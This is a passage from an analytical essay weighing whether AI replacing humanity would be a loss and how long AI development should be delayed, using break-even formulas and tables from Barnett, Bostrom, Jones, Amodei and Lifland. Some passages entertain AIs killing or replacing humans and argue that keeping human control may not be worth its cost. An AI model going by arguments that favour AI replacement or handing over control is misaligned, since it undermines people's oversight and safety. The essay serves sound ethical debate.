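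The new humans in scenario B are also strangers to the people they replace. If they inherited no languages, traditions or memories, B would preserve the biological species but little of what Scheffler cares about. Frick describes a similar case, in which each generation vanishes without trace before the next is born. He says the species survives but much of what we mean by "humanity" is lost. Barnett's experiment is therefore a fair test of attachment to *Homo sapiens* as a biological category, which is his target, but not of attachment to human civilisation.

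In Barnett's scenario A, the aliens arrive after everyone has had a long and happy life, whereas an AI that killed and replaced everyone this century would cut billions of lives short.

### Debts to the past and the future

One commenter on Barnett's post argued that each generation inherits obligations from the one before and owes others to the one after. Through contracts, inheritance and similar arrangements, the living already deal with people who don't yet exist, so they have no right to hand those people's influence to AIs. The commenter thought obligations to very distant generations were much weaker, which means this reason doesn't become astronomical as the future gets longer.

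It is hard to say whom a broken obligation would wrong, because if AIs replace the next generation before its members are conceived, nobody is left with a complaint. In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, Kaczmarek and Beard avoid this problem by arguing that causing extinction would wrong our forebears, who gave up life, limb and livelihood for the good of posterity.

In their main example, a stranger called Michael gives part of his liver to Jeff, who is dying. The operation shortens Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis within four months. Jeff seems to have wronged Michael by wasting what he gave. Kaczmarek and Beard think we would similarly wrong past people by throwing away the future that their sacrifices made possible.

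Finneron-Burns replied in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021). She argues that trust requires an agreement, and we can't have made one with the dead. Suppose I give my neighbours a million dollars, hoping they will pay for their children's education, and they spend it on a new kitchen. She thinks they haven't betrayed my trust.

In *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, Kaczmarek and Beard answer that the neighbours have betrayed it, but perhaps with adequate justification. A sacrifice gives its beneficiaries a reason to make good use of it, but nobody can oblige another person to accept a greater sacrifice than the original one, and duties to the past should broadly fit the long-term interests of the living. These limits make the duty plausible, but also stop it from justifying the deaths of many people who never agreed to give up their lives.

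Kaczmarek and Beard's account has a further problem when r is 1. It bases the duty on the good a sacrifice makes possible, not on the wishes of the person who made it. A soldier who died for his grandchildren's freedom would presumably be appalled to learn that machines had killed them. But if those machines flourish because of what earlier humans built, his sacrifice may have led to as much good as he could have hoped for. To explain why replacement would still wrong him, the account would have to give some weight to whom he meant to help.

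Past injustice might also give humanity a reason to survive, because only a surviving humanity could make amends for its own history. Toby Ord has suggested something like this, but Knutzen argues that we have reason to make amends if humanity survives, not a reason to ensure that it does, just as the need to feed people isn't a reason to have more people to feed.

### What the living could be asked to give up

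Finneron-Burns observes that the good of humanity and the good of individual people can conflict. For example, we could make people better off in ways that shorten humanity's future, or lengthen that future by making people worse off. She isn't sure that any value humanity has could outweigh the suffering of the people who make it up.

Suppose a policy would kill 200 million of the people now alive but lower the chance that AI kills everyone by one percentage point. It would save 80 million people in expectation, so by a simple count of lives it does more harm than good. The harm and benefit would be equal if being killed by an AI were 2.5 times as bad as dying from the policy's effects. If the policy lowered the risk by five points instead, it would save 400 million people in expectation, and concern for people now alive would be enough to justify it. Protecting existing people can therefore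 justify very large sacrifices, as long as the reduction in risk is also large.

Now add a value V for humanity as such, measured in present lives. The policy breaks even when

0.01 × (8 billion + V) = 200 million, or V = 12 billion

Humanity as such would have to matter one and a half times as much as everyone now alive combined. If V were one billion, the policy would save the equivalent of only 90 million lives. Frick's argument gives no figure for V, so it could in principle support the policy. But anyone who relies on it has to ask 200 million people to die for something beyond the welfare of any individual, and many of them may not care about it. Bennett himself treated his wish for humanity to continue as a personal preference. Completing science is an even weaker reason to ask people to die, especially if the AIs would complete it anyway.

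Scheffler's argument is less open to this objection because it appeals to what living people care about. If he is right that people care about humanity's survival more than they realise, many might accept shorter lives to protect it. They could reasonably make that sacrifice for themselves, but imposing it on a dying person who would rather have the cure is much harder to justify.

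## What the argument implies for delaying AI

If we slow AI down, a great many people could die during the delay who might otherwise have lived to receive a cure. If only existing people count, we have to weigh those deaths against the number of existing people the delay would be expected to save from extinction by AI.

Suppose that N people are alive, that m of them die each year, and that AI would eventually prevent the fraction f of those deaths. A delay of d years that lowers the probability of extinction by p breaks even when

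p × N = f × m × d

### A ten-year pause

In a 2025 exchange on the EA Forum, Barnett considered a ten-year pause that halves the risk from AI, from 2 percent to 1 percent. About 63 million people die each year, and the number is rising, so he took 68 million as the average for the decade. If AI would have saved them all, the pause would lead to 680 million deaths, or 8.3 percent of the world's population, while the lower risk would save only about 80 million people in expectation. Even a two-year pause with the same reduction in risk would lead to 136 million deaths.

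Barnett had taken the 2 percent from something his critic wrote years earlier. The critic replied that it was a deliberately cautious lower bound, and that a pause would probably cut the risk by notably more than one percentage point a year. A reduction that large would reverse the result, because the break-even rate is about 0.85 points a year. At 1.5 points a year, a ten-year pause would save 1.2 billion people in expectation and lose 680 million. But a risk of 2 percent can't fall by 15 points, so this reply requires a much higher starting risk. A ten-year pause can't break even unless the risk starts above about 8 percent.

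The figure of 680 million assumes that f is 1, meaning that AI would eventually prevent every death, including those from accidents and murder. If cures took twenty years to reach everyone, the number of extra deaths would be the same, because a ten-year pause would delay each stage by ten years. The number depends on the share of deaths that AI would eventually prevent and that ordinary medicine, or narrower AI tools still allowed during the pause, would not. If that share is half, the pause causes 340 million extra deaths and breaks even at about four percentage points.

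### The best date for existing people

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries have roughly a 0.07 percent chance of dying in any given year, and if medicine could keep everyone at that level, life expectancy would be 1 ÷ 0.0007, or about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence now, with a probability x that it kills everyone, then raises life expectancy when

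(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97 percent

The threshold is so high because the argument assumes superintelligence would add many years of life. If it added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the break-even risk would be 33 percent.

This comparison has only two options, launching now and never launching. Waiting may be better than either, because safety research can lower the risk in the meantime. In Bostrom's timing model, waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk has fallen to

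p* = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + g + δ)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), g is the rate at which safety work lowers the risk, and δ is the discount rate, or how much less people care about each later year. If the risk falls by a tenth of its size each year and people don't discount, p* is 18.6 percent. A starting risk of 20 percent takes about eight months to fall that far. With a discount rate of 3 percent a year, p* is 15.1 percent and the best delay is 2.6 years. Discounting reduces the value of the distant centuries that success would bring, so people have less reason to hurry.

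The table applies the formula to other cases. Each cell gives the best delay without discounting, then with a 3 percent rate.

| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None / none | None / none | 7 months / 7 months |
| 20% | None / none | 8 months / 2.6 years | 2.6 years / 2.6 years |
| 50% | None / 29 years | 9.4 years / 11.3 years | 3.9 years / 3.9 years |
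| 80% | 14 years / 76 years | 13.8 years / 15.8 years | 4.6 years / 4.6 years |

A delay of a few years is enough when safety research is fast, but when it is very slow, people who don't discount the future gain little by waiting unless the risk is enormous. Discounting can also favor a shorter delay, because impatient people want superintelligence sooner if life after it would be much better as well as longer.

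The interests of old and young people conflict, which the averages don't show. By the same formula, without discounting and with risk falling by a tenth each year, someone with ten years left should prefer an immediate launch if the risk starts below 48 percent. Someone with 55 years left should wait more than three years if the risk starts at 20 percent. The formula also assumes a constant death rate, which overstates young people's chance of dying in the next few years, so they could wait even longer.

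Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then test the system itself. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. He warns that a badly run pause could do harm, for example by moving the work to less careful countries or by becoming a permanent ban. If treatments for ageing arrived without advanced AI, fewer people would die during a delay, and the best delay would be longer.

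None of this tests the argument about astronomical loss. Bostrom deliberately counts only the interests of existing people, leaves the impersonal view for later work, and says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. One reader showed how much this restriction matters by supposing that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth each year, they could then wait almost eleven years instead of eight months, which would lower the risk at launch from 18.6 percent to about 6 percent.

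### Wealth and longer life

AI might also make people much richer. Bostrom cites a 2024 model by the economist Charles Jones, in which a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The planner's choice depends heavily on how fast the benefit of extra consumption falls as people get richer.

Suppose a year of life at today's standard of living is worth 6 units and being dead is worth 0. Let c be consumption as a multiple of today's. If the value of a year is 6 + ln(c), making everyone a hundred times richer raises it to 10.6, and people should accept a risk of extinction of up to 1 − 6/10.6, or 43 percent. If the value is instead 7 − 1/c, the same increase in wealth raises it only to 6.99, and the highest acceptable risk is 14 percent. Further wealth adds almost nothing, because the value can never exceed 7.

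Jones found the same contrast. With logarithmic utility, as in the first case, the gains from AI can justify a one-in-three chance of extinction. When the benefit of extra consumption falls at least as fast as in the second case, even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk.

Medicine is the exception, because extra years of life directly offset the years that extinction would take, however rich people already are. When Jones allows AI to lower mortality, even people who gain little from extra consumption should tolerate a large risk of extinction. The case for developing AI quickly therefore depends much more on curing disease and ageing than on economic growth.

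### Objections to counting life-years

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes Bostrom's restriction to people alive today. He calls the passage that sets the impersonal view aside a "deniability clause", because it would let Bostrom disown reckless policies that readers had drawn from his paper. This objection is about how people will use the calculation and doesn't show an error in the arithmetic. Bostrom told other critics that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, but that it might be part of a more complex view.

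Häggström also points out that living people care about more than their own welfare. He himself cares about future generations, and the model gives that concern no weight. He doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. He reports no survey to support this, and a participant in another discussion of the paper replied that falling birth rates and everyday spending suggest people care little about distant generations. But people who have few children may still want humanity to continue, so this evidence is weak too.

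Häggström's most serious objection is about consent, because it would still apply if every number in the model were right. A heart patient can refuse the operation. He thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree would be too much, since that would amount to a ban, but he would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone took such a gamble.

Another reader compared two bargains. In the first, there is a 97 percent chance that everybody dies, and otherwise everyone lives for 1,400 years. In the second, 97 percent of people are certain to die so that the other 3 percent can live that long. Life expectancy is the same in both, but most people would find the second monstrous. Bostrom replied that his threshold shows only when life expectancy rises, not what risk is acceptable, and that deliberately killing some of the population may differ morally from letting a technology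 advance.

The model also assumes that death is the worst possible outcome. If failure instead meant 1,400 years of misery, as bad as the 1,400 years after success would be good, the break-even risk would fall from 97 percent to about 49 percent.

### A wait of 60 to 90 days

Most current proposals involve much shorter delays than ten years. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, rejects a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable. But his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a law that would include a speed limit. After developing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the limit would exempt safety work and that a qualified agency could lengthen the wait.

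Bostrom gives the number of deaths as 170,000 a day. A single wait therefore costs at most

170,000 × 60 = 10.2 million lives, or 170,000 × 90 = 15.3 million

Dividing by eight billion gives about 0.13 to 0.19 percentage points, the reduction in extinction risk that would save as many people in expectation.

These figures assume that AI would otherwise prevent every death and that the wait delays every cure by its full length. They also treat a death from illness and a death caused by AI as equally bad, ignore future people, and leave out any other effects of the wait. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but that would not eliminate every cause of death. If AI would prevent only half of all deaths, the break-even reduction is half as large.

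The law would cause a longer delay than a single wait, however, if it applied to one model after another. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, models this case in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. His median estimates, which he stresses are very uncertain, are that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. If medical progress were also delayed by 3.5 to 5 months, 18 to 26 million people would die waiting, and the break-even reduction would be about 0.23 to 0.32 percentage points.

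Whether the wait passes this test depends mostly on the size of the initial risk. For someone who puts the risk at 20 percent, the required reduction is less than a fiftieth of that risk. For someone who puts it at 1 percent, the required reduction is between a quarter and a third, which is a lot to expect from a few months. The timing helps, because the wait begins once the stronger model exists and researchers can study it, much as in Bostrom's late pause. But if a company spent the wait on other work, people would still die because of the delay, and the risk would fall very little.

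The same method applies to longer slowdowns. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's view that "even an extra year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. A one-year delay loses at most 62 million lives, so to break even it must lower the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points. A two-year delay must lower it by about 1.6. If the risk is 10 percent, a two-year slowdown that lowered it by a quarter would save more existing people than it lost. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. If only existing people count, a delay that long is justified only if the risk is high now and the delay would greatly reduce it.

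### Other dangers during a delay

If the value ratio r is 0.9 and a billion years lie ahead, reducing the risk of replacement by one percentage point seemed to justify a million years of delay for a total utilitarian. But that calculation left out the other risks during the delay. Bostrom points out that a world without superintelligence still faces existential risks, and he expects them to grow as other technologies become more powerful.

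Let b be the yearly probability of a catastrophe that ends civilisation and leaves no successor, and suppose that advanced AI under human control would remove this danger. If we ignore the small value lost by starting later, a delay helps the far future only when

p × (1 − r) > b × d

If b is 0.01 percent per year, or about 1 percent per century, a ten-year delay loses 0.1 percent of the value of the human future. If r is 0.9, lowering the risk of replacement by one percentage point gains 0.01 × (1 − 0.9), also 0.1 percent. The break-even delay is therefore ten years rather than a million. If r is 0.2, the break-even delay rises to eighty years.

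A short delay is still easy to justify. With r at 0.9, a ninety-day delay has to reduce risk by only 0.025 percentage points, far less than would justify it for the sake of existing people alone. But a total utilitarian can justify a delay of many decades only if r is low, the delay greatly reduces risk, or other causes pose very little danger. The condition also assumes that AI would make the world safer in other respects. If AI made nuclear war or engineered plagues more likely, a delay would avoid some of those dangers too.

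### Keeping the choice open

When the expected value of r is exactly 1, the condition above gives no reason to delay. A commenter on Barnett's 2024 post argued that total utilitarians should still support alignment work, and perhaps a slowdown, because of option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Humans who keep control can still hand it over if they later learn that AIs would make better use of the stars. But if AIs take over and turn out to feel nothing, nobody can bring back the people they killed, and humans would probably be unable to regain control.

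Suppose again that r is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, but that people who kept control could find out which value is correct. If they handed over only when r was 1.5, the expected value of the future would be

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.25

The ability to choose later is then worth a quarter of the entire human future.

Barnett replied that this argument arbitrarily privileges human values, because it presumes that humans would choose well. Greenblatt stated the condition more precisely, saying that keeping humans in charge preserves your options only to the extent that those humans would share your outlook and make reasonable choices. People might refuse to hand control to wonderful successors out of attachment to their own kind, or might hand it to unfeeling ones that seemed charming.

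Let q be the probability that humans hand over when they should, and e the probability that they do so when they shouldn't. In this example, the expected value of keeping control is

1 + 0.25 × (q − e)

The option therefore has value even if humans are not wise, as long as they are more likely to hand over when it would be good than when it would be bad. If they never handed over when it would be bad, and did so only one time in ten when it would be good, the option would still be worth 2.5 percent of the human future, or 2.5 × 10^21 lives if that future holds 10^23. If their judgement were no better than chance, the option would be worth nothing.

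Barnett's reply is stronger if the AI future is better on average. Suppose r is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2, so that replacement has an expected value of 1.25, compared with 1 for the human future. Even if humans never handed over when r was 0.5, they would have to hand over more than half the time when it was 2 for control to be worth keeping. AIs might also reflect and change course, so human control isn't the only way to keep some choices open. But an AI that didn't care about welfare would have no reason to change a future that had none.

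Barnett adds that delay itself removes options, because the people who die waiting lose all of theirs. Bostrom says a delay could also become permanent if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, since each new group may find its own reasons to wait a few more decades. Option value is therefore a better argument for making AI safe and correctable than for postponing it indefinitely.

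### What the three views recommend

Barnett supports alignment work that doesn't slow AI down, because it makes existing people safer and has little downside for them. He is more critical of delay. In his 2024 post, he wrote that delay is probably harmful to existing people if AI has less than a one-in-three chance of causing extinction or something similarly bad.

The case for delaying AI depends on how much a delay would lower the risk, not on how large the risk is. In Bostrom's model without discounting, a risk of 20 percent that halves every year justifies waiting 2.6 years, while a risk of 50 percent that falls by only a hundredth each year justifies no wait at all. Barnett accepts that a brief pause could benefit existing people if it made AI much safer, but he doubts that it would.

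If delaying AI would leave humanity exposed to other dangers for so long that its overall chance of extinction rises, even people who value the survival of the species for its own sake should oppose the delay.

| View | Alignment work | Delaying AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarian, expected r clearly below 1 | Extremely valuable if it makes replacement less likely or raises r | Worthwhile if p × (1 − r) is greater than the risk from other dangers during the delay |
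| Total utilitarian, expected r about 1 | Roughly neutral, apart from option value | Worthwhile only if the option value is greater than the cost of other dangers |
| Total utilitarian, expected r clearly above 1 | Possibly harmful, unless humans would hand over when they should | Probably harmful, with the same exception |
| Person-affecting | Clearly valuable, because it protects people now alive and helps them benefit from AI | Worthwhile if it cuts extinction risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points per year of delay, or less if AI would prevent only some deaths |
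| Species-preserving | Clearly valuable | Worthwhile if it lowers the overall chance of human extinction, even at a heavy cost to people now alive |
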